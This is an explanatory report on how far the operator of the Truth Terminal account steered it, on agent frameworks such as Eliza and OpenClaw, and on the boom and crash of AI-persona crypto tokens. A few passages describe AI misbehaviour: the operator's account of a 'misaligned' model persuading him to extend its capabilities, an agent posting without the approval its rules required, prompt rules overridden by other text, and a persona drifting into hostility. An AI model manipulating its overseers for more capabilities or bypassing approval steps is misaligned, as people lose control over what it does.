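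IQ.wiki's biography of Ayrey, for example, exaggerates his claim. He said that the model writes its own tweets, but the biography says that it does so "without his intervention". The page also says that the chatbot runs its account and generates content "without human involvement", which contradicts what Ayrey had said about approving posts.

This information was publicly available. Birdwatch Archive (2024) preserves corrections that X users write for misleading posts. In one from 20 October, a user explains that a "semi-autonomous bot" writes the content and its human creator curates and posts it. The correction relies on earlier articles, so it adds no independent evidence. The Blockworks timeline says that Ayrey gave the model an account "to freely post its thoughts", but a few paragraphs later it says that he approves its tweets.

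The details of Ayrey's practice seem to have changed over time, but he apparently never gave up control of posting. The "yet" in his July 2024 remark about unsupervised posting suggests he expected to allow some later, but nobody has produced good evidence that he did. The interview with Agnew describes closer selection than Lazar's account does, so Ayrey may have intervened little on some days and much more on others. According to Pirate Wires, he was still holding back some tweets in 2025.

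Approval also didn't guarantee careful screening. Pirate Wires reports that the account once posted about a token because someone had threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Spam also got it to mention the RUSSELL token. If Ayrey approved both posts, he was probably screening for dangerous content and letting silly content through, even when it could move a market.

### How selection steers without writing

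An operator who only rejects dangerous drafts changes an account much less than one who looks for the best draft. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are dangerous and another 5% mention some harmless topic. If the operator discards the dangerous drafts and publishes the first one that passes, the topic will appear in 5.6% of posts (5 in 90). The model's other habits will also appear in nearly their original proportions.

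Now suppose the operator likes the topic and reads 20 drafts for every post. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.95^20, or 36%, so at least one does 64% of the time. If the operator always publishes a draft that mentions the topic when there is one, its share of posts rises from one in 20 to almost two in three, without the operator writing any of them. Followers will reasonably conclude that the model is obsessed with the topic.

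Selecting partway through a draft is even more powerful, and Ayrey's description of navigating "down into branches of novelty" suggests that he worked this way. If a train of thought has five steps and the model takes each one a quarter of the time, about one draft in 1,000 will complete all five. An operator who reads 20 finished drafts therefore has only a 2% chance of finding one that does. An operator who stops after each step, reads four alternatives and continues from the right one has a 15% chance, after reading only 20 fragments.

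These choices can also affect later drafts. In the podcast transcript from ChainCatcher, Andreessen says that Ayrey gave the model a memory and let it read replies to its posts. A published post could influence later ones through the memory and the replies. If this raised the topic's share of drafts from 5% to 10%, a batch of 20 would have an 88% chance of including it. Ayrey calls the followers' influence "audience capture", a term that usually refers to performers who gradually become whatever their fans reward. He wrote that the audience put "evolutionary pressure" on the character.

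An operator can only choose among the drafts he reads, though. If the model writes a certain line once in 10,000 drafts, an operator who reads 20 has about a 0.2% chance of finding it. Ayrey could not have kept up months of goatse posts by selection alone if the model had rarely written about goatse. But he could easily have made a frequent topic look like a constant one.

### How Ayrey obtained the GOAT endorsement

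On the night of the launch, Ayrey publicly asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed GOAT. He said that he put the question to the model repeatedly, that it endorsed the coin in every branch, and that he then approved the endorsement. In a shorter version, which Know Your Meme summarizes, he left out his own question and said that somebody tagged Truth Terminal about the coin and it decided to start promoting GOAT.

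Asking repeatedly was a sensible precaution. If Ayrey had drawn 20 branches and published the only one in favor, the endorsement would have been much more his choice than the model's. Provided he described the branches accurately, their agreement makes that unlikely. It is also evidence of a stable tendency, since the model nearly always continued that text with an endorsement.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many branches Ayrey drew, which is unclear. A model that endorses the coin 74% of the time will give ten endorsements out of ten about once in 20 attempts. To give 30 out of 30 equally often, it would have to endorse the coin over 90% of the time. The temperature setting also matters, because lower temperatures make branches more alike. If the model gives "yes" a 75% chance and "no" a 25% chance at temperature 1, "yes" rises to 90% at temperature 0.5. At temperatures close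 to zero, every branch would be practically the same, and Ayrey would learn almost nothing by drawing more.

The prompt also made a yes more likely. The account had just promised to write Goatseus Maximus into existence, and on the same day had proposed a collection of goatse NFTs (unique digital collectibles). Users and Ayrey had then told it that it had succeeded. To reject GOAT, the model would have had to contradict much of the text it was continuing. A better test would have been to ask the same question about a coin with a dull name and no connection to the gospel. If the model had endorsed that coin in every branch too, its answer about GOAT would have reflected a general tendency to say yes.

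None of this shows that the model intended to get rich. An intention would have to stay the same when the question was worded differently, and a plan would also have to connect the endorsement to later steps, such as getting people to buy and then selling at the right time. The account gave several reasons for wanting money or promoting the coin, but they don't form a single plan. When Andreessen made his offer, it posted that it was "OK with making money" only if this fit its core goals of fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the goatse singularity. Later it called GOAT a "trojan horse" for spreading its influence. Pirate Wires also lists a data center and some forests among its reasons. Ayrey, who knew the model best, told Agnew that it talked like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler."

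### Dividing up the decisions

"Autonomous" covers several separate activities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Activity | Who did it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | The model proposed them. Ayrey shaped them through training and selection, and strangers through their replies. | Mixed. The public posts show the topics but not the rejected drafts. |
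| Wording | The model | Fairly good, but it comes mostly from Ayrey, who held GOAT. |
| Timing | Ayrey, who released the posts | Good for 2024, when he repeatedly described approving them. Weaker for later years. |
| Answering money requests | The model drafted the answers. Ayrey chose which requests it answered and approved the replies. | Good for Andreessen and GOAT, whose exchanges were public. Poor for the requests it ignored. |
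| Moving funds | Ayrey, and later a committee with him | Strong. He acknowledged controlling the wallet, and the model had no means of signing a payment. |

The evidence on funds is the most convincing, partly because Ayrey would have had a more exciting story about an AI millionaire if he had claimed that the model controlled its own wallet. Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) reports that an X user prompted the account to create a Solana wallet, but the model could only write about one, so somebody else, apparently Ayrey, had to set it up.

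The model could in principle write "twitter post" whenever the software ran it, but it could not start itself or publish a draft that Ayrey held back. Strangers sometimes had more influence than the model or Ayrey over when a post went out, as with the post about RUSSELL.

### Was the dog walking the owner?

Ayrey compares himself, with some reason, to an owner whose dog is walking him. According to Andreessen, the model wrote as though it had an exocortex, an external brain that could carry out tasks for it on the internet, and Ayrey responded by starting to build one. He also gave the model an X account and an image generator. In October 2024 he described this as a misaligned model using humor and charisma to persuade a human to extend its capabilities.

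The comparison describes how Ayrey found his direction better than it describes who had control, because a dog can choose the route while its owner holds the leash. Ayrey did hold back when it mattered to him. In the same October post, he acknowledged "a strong pull" toward letting the model make transactions, but he called that the least interesting part of the project and didn't give the model the key. Protos points out that Ayrey could change the system's code or shut it down whenever he liked.

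Fabian Stelzer, an artist who works with AI, sees the audience as suspending its disbelief. On this view, followers know that a person is involved somewhere and enjoy the character anyway, as they would in a theater. The playful exchange between Andreessen and the account fits this well. The typo crash fits less well, since a typo shouldn't bother people who already know a person is involved. But a trader who never believed in the AI could still have sold that day, expecting the believers to sell, so the crash can't show how many people had been fooled.

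Ayrey almost certainly had some influence on the model's exchange with Andreessen. It began when Andreessen shared a post by Ayrey about what the model would do with $5 million, and Ayrey controlled which replies went out, so he could have encouraged the conversation by picking the funniest answers. The Blockworks writer suspected that Ayrey had nudged the model toward Andreessen, because hundreds of people had been promoting tokens to the account for months and yet it had focused on a famous investor. But the account was only three weeks old when it negotiated with Andreessen, so most of those promoters must have come later. Andreessen was also one of its earliest followers and wrote to it publicly, so the model had little need to seek him out.

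Full branch logs would settle much of this if they included every draft, the complete text the model was given each time, the temperature, and which drafts Ayrey rejected, cut short or edited. Ayrey was mostly a filter if goatse appeared in 40% of both the drafts and the posts, but closer to a co-author if it rose from 5% of the drafts to 64% of the posts. The logs for 8 July would show whether the model kept returning to Andreessen on its own or Ayrey kept adding Andreessen's messages to its input. The logs for the night of the launch would show how many times Ayrey asked about GOAT and how he worded the questions.

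The logs could also test the dog comparison by showing whether requests for a wallet or an image generator appeared in drafts before Ayrey mentioned them. They would be less useful for testing Stelzer's view, which is about what followers believed. The chat logs that Ayrey sent Andreessen can't replace these records because they don't show which posts Ayrey rejected. Ideally, someone other than Ayrey would have the complete record, or would have the original model and could ask it the same questions again.

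## How does software run a persona account?

Ayrey chose what Truth Terminal's model read, picked among its drafts and held the wallet keys. Later operators could leave most of this work to an agent framework, software that connects a language model to a character description, a memory and tools such as posting or sending payments. The operator describes the character in a text file and supplies access keys for an X account. The software then finds messages, gets replies from the model and publishes them without human review unless the operator arranges it.

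Eliza, the best-known framework for crypto personas, came out of ai16z, a crypto project whose name parodies the venture firm a16z. The project renamed itself elizaOS in January 2025. The paper *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a central program, called the runtime, that stays on and coordinates everything else. Clients connect it to X, Discord or Telegram, an adapter connects it to a database, and plugins add other abilities, from making images to trading tokens. All of this is ordinary code that the operator can change.

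None of it seems to make the model more capable. When Gao and colleagues had three Eliza agents vote on answers to GAIA, a set of practical problems requiring skills like web browsing, the agents got 19% right, compared with 29% for GPT-4o. Eliza's advantage is that it connects a model to many services with little effort.

### The character file

Only a name and a short biography are compulsory, and the smallest example in elizaOS's *Character Interface*, an Italian chef, has three lines. Here is a slightly longer file for an invented persona:

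```json
{
  "name": "Brother Turnip",
  "bio": ["A monk who believes root vegetables can predict the weather."],
  "adjectives": ["solemn", "gullible"],
  "topics": ["gardening", "rain"],
  "style": {
    "all": ["Never use exclamation marks."],
    "post": ["Stay under 200 characters."]
  },
  "postExamples": ["The beets were restless last night. Bring a coat."],
  "plugins": [
    "@elizaos/plugin-bootstrap",
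    "@elizaos/plugin-openai",
    "@elizaos/plugin-twitter"
  ]
}
```

The model never receives the file in this form. The runtime turns it into a prompt and adds whatever else the model needs at that moment. If a follower called Ana asks Brother Turnip about the weekend, the prompt might look roughly like this:

```text
You are Brother Turnip, an autonomous AI agent powered by elizaOS.
A monk who believes root vegetables can predict the weather.
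You are solemn and gullible.
You talk about gardening and rain.
Never use exclamation marks.
```

Time: Thursday, 4:10 p.m.
Known fact: Ana grows turnips on a balcony in Leeds.
New message from Ana: Will it rain on Saturday?

Write Brother Turnip's next message.
Available actions: REPLY, IGNORE, GENERATE_IMAGE.
```

The first five lines come from the character file. The three in the middle come from providers, components that fetch current information and write it into the prompt. elizaOS's *Complete Developer Guide* lists 17 of them, including one called ANXIETY for the agent's "emotional state", which the model receives as text like the rest of the prompt. The length limit and the sample post are missing because the runtime uses them only when it asks for a new post, and here Brother Turnip is answering a message.

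The opening sentence is Eliza's default, according to elizaOS's *Personality and Behavior*. The runtime uses it unless the operator has written a replacement, even if a person approves every post. A persona that tells its followers it is autonomous may therefore only be repeating its prompt.

Operators can choose a ready-made style in the setup program instead of writing a character themselves. The style fills in the biography, tone and examples in one step. In the original 2024 format, according to ai16z's *Character Files*, the software shuffled the statements in the biography to add variety, so two replies from the same persona could start from slightly different descriptions.

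### From a mention to a reply

elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* divides the handling of a message into twelve steps. For Ana's question, these are the important ones:

1. The X connector looks for new mentions, every two minutes by default, and finds hers.
2. The runtime checks that the persona didn't write the message itself, which prevents it from talking to itself forever.
3. It saves the message to memory.
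4. A small, cheap model decides whether the message deserves an answer. Private messages skip this step and always get one.
5. The providers gather the context, and the runtime assembles the prompt.
6. A larger model returns a line of reasoning, the names of the actions it has chosen, and a reply, such as "The turnips are sweating. Carry an umbrella."
7. The runtime checks that the reasoning and the actions are both there. If not, it asks again, up to three times. It also drops the reply if a newer message has arrived in the same conversation.
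8. It publishes the reply and carries out any other actions.
9. Once the conversation is long enough, a model reviews it and saves new facts, for instance that Ana has plans for Saturday.

Step 7 checks only a reply's format, so a reply that libeled someone or recommended a worthless coin would pass if the model had formatted it correctly. Ayrey, by contrast, screened drafts for dangerous content.

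The runtime saves a message before it determines whether to answer, so a stranger's words enter the persona's memory even if the persona doesn't reply.

### How it remembers

The model retains no information between calls. The database stores the history, and the runtime must select the few items worth including in the next prompt. It includes the most recent messages automatically. It finds older ones using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings.

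Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the comparison is easier to follow if each list has only two. Ana's new question might be (4, 3), an old message about her turnips (3, 4), and one about bitcoin (4, −3). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which are both 5 in each comparison here. The turnip message scores (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and the bitcoin message (16 − 9) ÷ 25, or 0.28. In an example from elizaOS's *Memory & State*, the search returns at most ten items that score above 0.8, so only the turnip message would be added to the prompt.

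The same guide has sample code for one routine that deletes messages after 30 days and another that replaces those over a week old with a summary written by a model. A persona that runs for months therefore works largely from its own summaries and extracted facts. If a model saved a joke as a fact in March, the persona could still be repeating it in June, after the original message has been deleted.

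### Posting and paying with nobody watching

Eliza also posts without anyone asking it to. A timer starts the model at random intervals, by default every 90 to 180 minutes, or about 11 posts a day. The code in elizaOS's *Developer Guide* for the X plugin generates a post, checks its length, publishes it and resets the timer, with no step for human approval.

Automatic posting is on by default in elizaOS's *Twitter/X Connector* page but off in the developer guide. Both turn on automatic replies to mentions. A new operator who follows the connector page and changes nothing will be running an unattended model.

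An operator can still get involved. Gao and colleagues list human participation among Eliza's features, and a programmer could add an approval step. In its "dry run" setting, the software writes posts without publishing them, so a person could read the drafts and post the good ones by hand. But selecting as heavily as Ayrey may have done would be hard work at Eliza's pace, because choosing each of 11 daily posts from 20 drafts means reading 220 drafts a day, not counting replies.

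Payments work much like posts. The model writes the name of an action, and the plugin's code carries it out. Gao and colleagues give the example of a plugin for the Solana blockchain that can transfer tokens, swap one for another and trade on pump.fun. Before a swap, the code calculates a trust score and stops if the score is below a minimum. It also sets the purchase amount by how strong the case for the token seems, from nothing for no conviction to a larger sum for high conviction. These safeguards are automated, and no person has to approve the trade.

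The setup program can create wallet keys or import existing ones, and it stores them in a settings file on the operator's machine. The operator still has custody, as does anyone else who can read that file, but the software can sign a payment in response to a stranger's message while the operator is asleep. An Eliza persona with this plugin can therefore spend money itself, whereas Truth Terminal could only ask Ayrey for it.

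### GAME, ZerePy and OpenClaw

Three other frameworks handle the same problems differently. GAME comes from Virtuals, a platform where people launch agents with their own tokens. Zerebro's makers released ZerePy so that others could run similar accounts. The programmer Peter Steinberger introduced OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It is mainly a personal assistant that people message through apps like WhatsApp, but it can also run a persona account.

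| Framework | How the operator specifies the persona | What can happen unattended | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliza | A character file with biography, style and examples | Timed posts, replies to mentions and, with a wallet plugin, trades | Dry-run mode, settings, or an approval step the operator programs |
| GAME | A written goal and description, plus a list of permitted functions | A planning model picks the next task and calls functions to do it | By leaving functions out or putting checks inside them |
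| ZerePy | A file with biography, traits, sample posts and a weight for each task | A loop of posts, replies and likes | By changing the weights, stopping the loop or giving single commands by hand |
| OpenClaw | SOUL.md, a text file written in ordinary prose | Anything its tools allow, at regular intervals | Written rules to ask first and, since version 2.0, stronger approval controls |

The frameworks differ most in how they choose a persona's next action. Eliza acts on a timer or when a message arrives. ZerePy picks actions at random according to set weights, regardless of the persona's character. If posting and replying each have a weight of 1 and liking has a weight of 2, about half of the actions will be likes. In GAME, the model plans the actions. If an operator sets the goal "become the most popular monk on X", the model chooses whether to post a joke, reply to a celebrity or send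 a payment. GAME personas therefore come closest to choosing their own actions, but they can use only the functions the developer has supplied.

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the file in full. The rest is mostly advice on manners, such as having opinions and not gushing. A second file, AGENTS.md, holds working rules, and a third, HEARTBEAT.md, is a checklist the model goes through each time a timer activates it. OpenClaw can let an agent edit its own SOUL.md, and the default text includes an instruction to tell the user if it does. Wilson and colleagues cite a case in which an agent's personality drifted and it became hostile.

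OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md requires the agent to ask before "sending emails, tweets, public posts". This rule should make OpenClaw much more cautious than Eliza, but it is only text in a prompt, and other text can override it. Wilson and colleagues ran an agent with the default rules on Moltbook for a week, and it posted publicly without anyone approving each message because their checklist told it to comment in every session. Since they wrote the checklist, they had arguably given permission. But an OpenClaw agent with access to X can post if given a persuasive enough reason, whereas a function that GAME's developer leaves out can't run at all.

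### Where the projects stood in 2026

Eliza's design was still in use in July 2026, when elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow* described the same twelve steps as a year earlier, but its connection to X had become less central. According to the connector's page, the plugin is missing from the project's own list, and users should check whether it is available to them. The setup program now looks for extra skills on ClawHub, a library built for Eliza's newer rival, OpenClaw.

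OpenClaw had the most eventful year, with OpenAI hiring Steinberger in February and Meta buying Moltbook in March. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that public interest peaked in March and had cooled considerably by the end of August, when version 2.0 came out. The new version is more for companies than hobbyists. It lets several people share an agent, and it adds stronger isolation from the rest of the computer, role-based permissions, and records of what the agent did. An operator could use the same controls to supervise a persona account, though the system is designed for office work.

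GAME and ZerePy date from the agent-token boom of late 2024. Most of ZerePy's development happened that winter. Virtuals has since put much of its effort into commerce between agents.

Specialized crypto frameworks are also less useful than they were, because an operator can now put a persona on X without them by using a general-purpose agent. X's documentation for AI agents describes a server that gives them access to more than 200 of the site's functions through a common standard for connecting models to tools.

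Payment standards are the newest addition. The crypto exchange Coinbase introduced one, x402, in 2025. When a program requests something that costs money, the website returns a price. The program then signs a payment in a dollar-linked token and repeats the request with proof of payment. Virtuals has its own protocol for agents that hire one another, which holds the buyer's money until the work has been delivered and judged. A persona could use either to buy its own images, as Truth Terminal did by negotiating with Ayrey. Most persona accounts have little need for them, because posting jokes doesn't require buying anything. The standards cover only how to pay, so whoever holds the keys still sets the limits on how much a persona may spend.

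### Does the character text change what an agent does?

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. One was a control with the default files. Four had different SOUL.md files, four ran on different models, and four had different rules in AGENTS.md. Everything else stayed the same within each comparison. A timer woke each agent every 20 minutes for a week, and each ran about 400 sessions.

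The four personalities were designed to be very different. Oracle was meant to speak rarely and never explain itself, Explainer to explain every idea fully, Contrarian to challenge any consensus, and Mirror to adopt the tone of whoever it was talking to. The four sets of rules covered each combination of high or low autonomy, with or without memory of earlier sessions.

| What varied | Average words per message | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Communities joined in |
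|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 3 to 33 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 14 to 20 | 1 to 6 |
| Rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 11 |
| Control | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Personality affected the agents' behavior more than the model or the set of rules did. The wordiest personality wrote 28 times as much per message as the tersest, compared with a ratio of 2.3 between models and 1.4 between sets of rules. Of all 13 agents, the Contrarian agent asked the most questions and disagreed the most.

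This is partly because of how the researchers set up the test. Oracle's file described one precise sentence as better than a paragraph, and Explainer's called for headings or numbered steps in long answers, so message length mainly measured whether the agents followed instructions about length. The rules in AGENTS.md were mostly about caution. If the researchers had written four mildly different personalities and one rule limiting messages to ten words, the rules might have had the larger effect.

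Each setting also had only one agent. Two identical agents could have behaved quite differently over a week, depending on which conversations they joined, and a second control agent would have shown how differently. Differences as large as those between Oracle and Explainer are surely real, but some smaller ones may be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues told an agent called Ghost to keep its messages short and to think carefully before joining new communities. It wrote the longest messages of the four agents in its group and took part in 11 communities, more than any other agent in the study. The researchers suggest that Ghost moved between so many communities because it had no memory and couldn't form habits. Sentinel, which had the same rules plus a memory, stayed in four communities, which fits that explanation. Whatever the cause, Ghost's rules did not have the effect an operator would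 have expected. The study didn't measure dangerous behavior, so it can't show how well such rules prevent harm.

The choice of model also seems to have affected where agents took part, although the paper concludes that it had little effect. The agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 never left the main community, while the control, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same files, took part in eight communities.

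A year earlier, Kruijssen and Emmons (2025) gave agents personality tests in *Deterministic AI Agent Personality Expression through Standard Psychological Diagnostics*. They used a model to write ten characters, each with scores from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and a matching Myers-Briggs type. They put each description in the prompt and had the agent answer 50 questions on the Big Five test and 70 on the Myers-Briggs, which they call pseudoscientific but included because it is popular. Then they compared the results with the description, using 16 measures on which 1 meant a perfect match.

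The stronger models kept to their characters better. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, averaged 0.63, while GPT-4o and o3-mini reached 0.78 and o1 reached 0.79. Asking the agents to justify each answer made most of them slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 130 examples of a different writing style barely changed its score, which was 0.76.

These tests measure something narrower than Wilson and colleagues' week on Moltbook. If an agent has just been told it is highly extraverted and then answers that it enjoys parties, it has shown that it can apply the description. The agents were meant to trade, and their descriptions covered their appetite for risk, but the tests didn't check whether a character described as cautious would trade cautiously. Together, the two studies give good evidence that a prompt can control how a persona talks, but the evidence that it controls what a persona does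 is much weaker, and Ghost is a reason to doubt that it does.

### A persona in a prompt or in the weights

Truth Terminal's character came mainly from fine-tuning, which changed the model's internal numbers, called weights. An Eliza or OpenClaw persona is normally defined only in its prompt.

Writing a prompt is far cheaper than fine-tuning a model. Brother Turnip's file takes ten minutes to write and needs no special equipment. The runtime has to send the description with every request, but if a persona sends a 1,000-token description 500 times a day, that adds half a million tokens, which cost 50 cents at one dollar per million. Fine-tuning requires training data, computing time and somebody who knows how to do it. Mistakes in fine-tuning also take longer to fix. Ayrey would have had to retrain the model to remove the effects of his oversampling bug, while an operator can delete a bad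 line from a character file in seconds.

Prompting and fine-tuning are more evenly matched on stability. Everything else in the prompt can affect a prompted persona, including messages from strangers who may want it to act differently. The persona also depends on the underlying model. Wilson and colleagues found that the same default files produced messages twice as long on Claude Opus 4.7 as on GPT 5.4. If a company retires the model, the persona's manner may change overnight. A fine-tuned persona keeps its habits even when the prompt doesn't mention them, and an operator who has the weights can keep running the same model indefinitely. But moving those habits to a better model requires new training. Kruijssen and Emmons' result doesn't show which method keeps a character more stable, because they fine-tuned only the writing style and left the personality in the prompt.

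The biggest difference is how easily others can copy the persona. Anyone who obtains a character file can run the same persona that day, and a persistent user can sometimes get a model to reveal much of its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model like Truth Terminal's takes up about 140 gigabytes in its usual format, and outsiders can't download it unless the owner releases it. They can imitate its published posts, but they don't have the diary and strange conversations used to train it. ZerePy's makers published the software for running an account like Zerebro but told users to fine-tune their own model if they wanted similarly creative writing.

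## Why did tokens tied to AI personas boom and collapse?

Agent tokens boomed because traders who had missed GOAT were looking for the next one, new platforms gave them thousands of candidates, and the whole crypto market was rising. The tokens collapsed because little except new buyers had supported their prices. The first sharp fall came in early January 2025, before several events that people later blamed for it.

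### The sector's total value

The table below shows the total market capitalization of all tokens that CoinGecko labels "AI agents". The 2024 figures come from CoinGecko's *2024 Annual Crypto Industry Report*, and the latest figure comes from its price page, *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*. BeInCrypto reported CoinGecko's total for early 2025.

| Date | Market capitalization | Change since the previous date |
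|---|---|---|
| Start of October 2024 | $4.8 billion | |
| End of December 2024 | $15.5 billion | +223% |
| Early 2025, after the crash | Just under $5 billion | About −68% |
| Mid-2026 | $2.8 billion | About −44% |

The total market value of AI agent tokens peaked in early January 2025, but the size of the peak is uncertain. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) puts it at over $15 billion. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* gives a total of $11.3 billion after the fall, which implies a peak of about $20 billion. Blockworks used another tracker, cookie.fun, which may count different tokens.

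The table probably understates how far persona tokens fell, because CoinGecko's category has always included other tokens too. The category was already worth $4.8 billion before GOAT existed, and in mid-2026 Venice, FET, VIRTUAL and Kite made up more than half of its value. Of these four, only VIRTUAL has much to do with persona accounts. GOAT, VIRTUAL and ai16z have each lost more than 90% of their peak value. CoinGecko may also have changed what it counts, since GOAT is missing from the mid-2026 list although it was probably large enough to appear.

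In the last quarter of 2024, the crypto market grew by 46%, helped by Donald Trump's election, while the agent category more than tripled. VIRTUAL, the currency of the agent platform Virtuals, rose about 77-fold. Four Pillars attributes much of that rise to Virtuals having built its agents before GOAT made traders want them.

### How Virtuals tied its agents to one currency

A creator pays a fee of 100 VIRTUAL to launch an agent token on Virtuals. Others then buy the token with VIRTUAL on a bonding curve, much as pump.fun's users buy new coins with SOL. According to Forkast, once the token's pool holds 42,000 VIRTUAL, the software moves trading to Uniswap, a larger exchange, and locks the pool for ten years. That threshold was worth about $210,000 at VIRTUAL's peak price of just over $5, and about $23,000 in mid-2026.

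An agent token's creator can buy first, when tokens are very cheap. According to a guide by Pear by Virtuals, 2,000 VIRTUAL, then about $3,000, bought 24.8% of the supply. These numbers fit a price curve that starts as though buyers had already paid in 6,000 VIRTUAL, with a 1% fee on purchases. After the fee, the creator adds 1,980 VIRTUAL and gets 1,980 ÷ 7,980 of the supply.

Datawallet's *What is Virtuals Protocol?* explains that every agent token trades against VIRTUAL. Anyone starting with dollars therefore had to buy VIRTUAL before buying an agent token. The VIRTUAL they spent stayed in that agent's pool until someone sold agent tokens back, so demand for agent tokens both increased demand for VIRTUAL and reduced the amount for sale.

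The link worked in the other direction too, because the pools priced each agent's token in VIRTUAL. Suppose a token costs 0.01 VIRTUAL, or two cents when VIRTUAL is at $2. If the token's price in VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL's price in dollars both double, the token costs eight cents. If both then halve, it is back to two cents, and anyone who bought at the top has lost 75%. Other agents' tokens would also rise and fall in dollars with VIRTUAL, even if nobody traded them.

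VIRTUAL's market capitalization reached $4.6 billion on 1 January 2025 and fell to $811 million within months, according to BeInCrypto. In April Virtuals introduced a new launch system, Genesis. According to DWF Labs, Genesis replaced the bonding curve and allocated tokens by people's activity on the platform, to reduce the advantage of insiders and fast-trading bots. The Defiant's *AI Agent Token VIRTUAL Surges 32% on Genesis Launch Updates* reports that VIRTUAL rose 130% in a week and passed $1 billion again. By mid-2026 its market capitalization had fallen to $353 million.

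Virtuals still had about 90% of the combined value of the 13 agent projects with listed tokens that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) compared. Most of the tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

### ai16z: a fund worth a fraction of its token

The programmer Shaw Walters launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 through daos.fun, a Solana website for investment funds with tradable tokens. In *ai16z week1*, a collection of posts from the launch, he calls it "the first AI fund" and says an AI version of Marc Andreessen leads it. He wrote that the aim was to beat the real Andreessen at investing.

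ai16z made the most concrete promise of the four projects covered here. The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* explains that if a daos.fun fund succeeded, holders could redeem their tokens for its assets, or sell the tokens if the market valued them more highly. But after Andreessen mentioned ai16z, its market capitalization approached $100 million, roughly 100 times the $1 million or so that the fund held. Most of the fund's holdings were in the token of another persona Walters had made.

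The gap between ai16z's market value and its fund's assets never closed. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) puts the token's peak market capitalization at $2.7 billion and the most the fund ever held at $23 million. The token could have lost 99% of its peak value and still been worth more than the fund's assets. On 30 November 2025 the fund held about $139,000, or about $1.40 for each of its 101,025 holders if shared equally.

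The project exchanged ai16z for a new token, ELIZAOS, which was worth $3.9 million in mid-2026. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* later valued ai16z at about $305,000. The lower figure may cover only old tokens that holders never exchanged, or the price may have fallen further. Walters, who had just settled a class action, said he owned none.

It is also unclear how much investing the AI version of Andreessen did. The blockchain records each trade, but Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had started it. Members of the Eliza team told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

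### aixbt, Luna and Zerebro

The persona aixbt posted market commentary on X and later had a dashboard that tracked crypto news and large traders. According to CoinGecko, it received 17.3% of the attention paid to AI agents at the start of January 2025, nearly twice ai16z's share. Anyone could read its posts for free, so holders of its token, which traded on Virtuals, were mostly betting that the persona would stay popular.

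The bet looked sound for a short time. Blockworks reports that in the week of the January crash, aixbt fell 28% and VIRTUAL fell 46%. Since aixbt traded against VIRTUAL, it must have gained about a third in VIRTUAL terms, so some people still wanted this persona while they were selling the rest. By mid-2026, though, all aixbt tokens together were worth $18.7 million. Yu and colleagues counted 421,080 holders in November 2025 and found $3,393 in the agent's wallet, or less than a cent per holder. The wallet doesn't show everything the business earned, but its balance shows that no pool of assets backed the token.

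Luna, the first agent on Virtuals, was the vocalist of an AI girl band. Collective Shift's *Virtuals Protocol* credits it with over 500,000 followers on TikTok. According to Four Pillars, Luna rose as a virtual influencer, then became an autonomous agent as traders' interest turned toward agents after GOAT.

Virtuals promoted agent tokens as a form of co-ownership, which sounded like a share in a performer's earnings. According to Datawallet, users would pay agents in VIRTUAL, and the fees would cover running costs and further development. Coin Bureau warns in an October 2026 guide that owning an agent token doesn't automatically mean owning the business, and that any right to revenue depends on the project. Luna's holders could trade their tokens for VIRTUAL. But even if the tokens had kept their full value in VIRTUAL from early January 2025 to mid-2026, holders would have lost about 89%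 in dollars, because VIRTUAL fell from over $5 to 54 cents.

Zerebro was closer to Truth Terminal, with strange, fragmented posts. Its token launched on pump.fun, as GOAT had. Zerebro's makers also released a framework, ZerePy, that people could use without buying the token. Most wallets that held the token lost money, though the typical loss was tiny.

### Did agent tokens fall more than other memecoins?

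Tokens tied to AI personas collapsed in the first quarter of 2025. VanEck's *Crypto Monthly Recap for April 2025* (2025) gives losses for agent tokens and for an index of the six largest memecoins, and its April figures imply bitcoin's loss up to the end of March. Unlock Blockchain, citing CoinGecko, gives the figure for the whole market.

| Group | Change, January to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI agent tokens | −81% |
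| Six largest memecoins | −55% |
| All crypto | −18.6% |
| Bitcoin | About −12% |

Someone who put $100 into each of the first two groups at New Year had about $19 left in agents and $45 in memecoins. But the large memecoins make memecoins in general look better than they were, because they include old coins like Dogecoin that have survived earlier crashes. Newer memecoins did worse. CoinGecko's *2025 State of Memecoins Report* (2025) shows that coins from launch platforms such as pump.fun fell from 20.5% of total memecoin value in January 2025 to 13.8% in November, while the total was shrinking. Some of the extra loss on agent tokens was therefore probably typical of new, small coins.

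Over the whole of 2025 the gap looks smaller. Lim (2025), in *Major Crypto Narratives Record -77% to +186% Returns in 2025*, found average losses of 50% for the ten largest AI tokens and 32% for the ten largest memecoins. But Lim ranked the tokens by their size in late December, so the averages leave out those that had collapsed and dropped out of the top ten. The memecoin average also includes Ribbita, an agent token from Virtuals that avoided the heavy losses of the other large memecoins.

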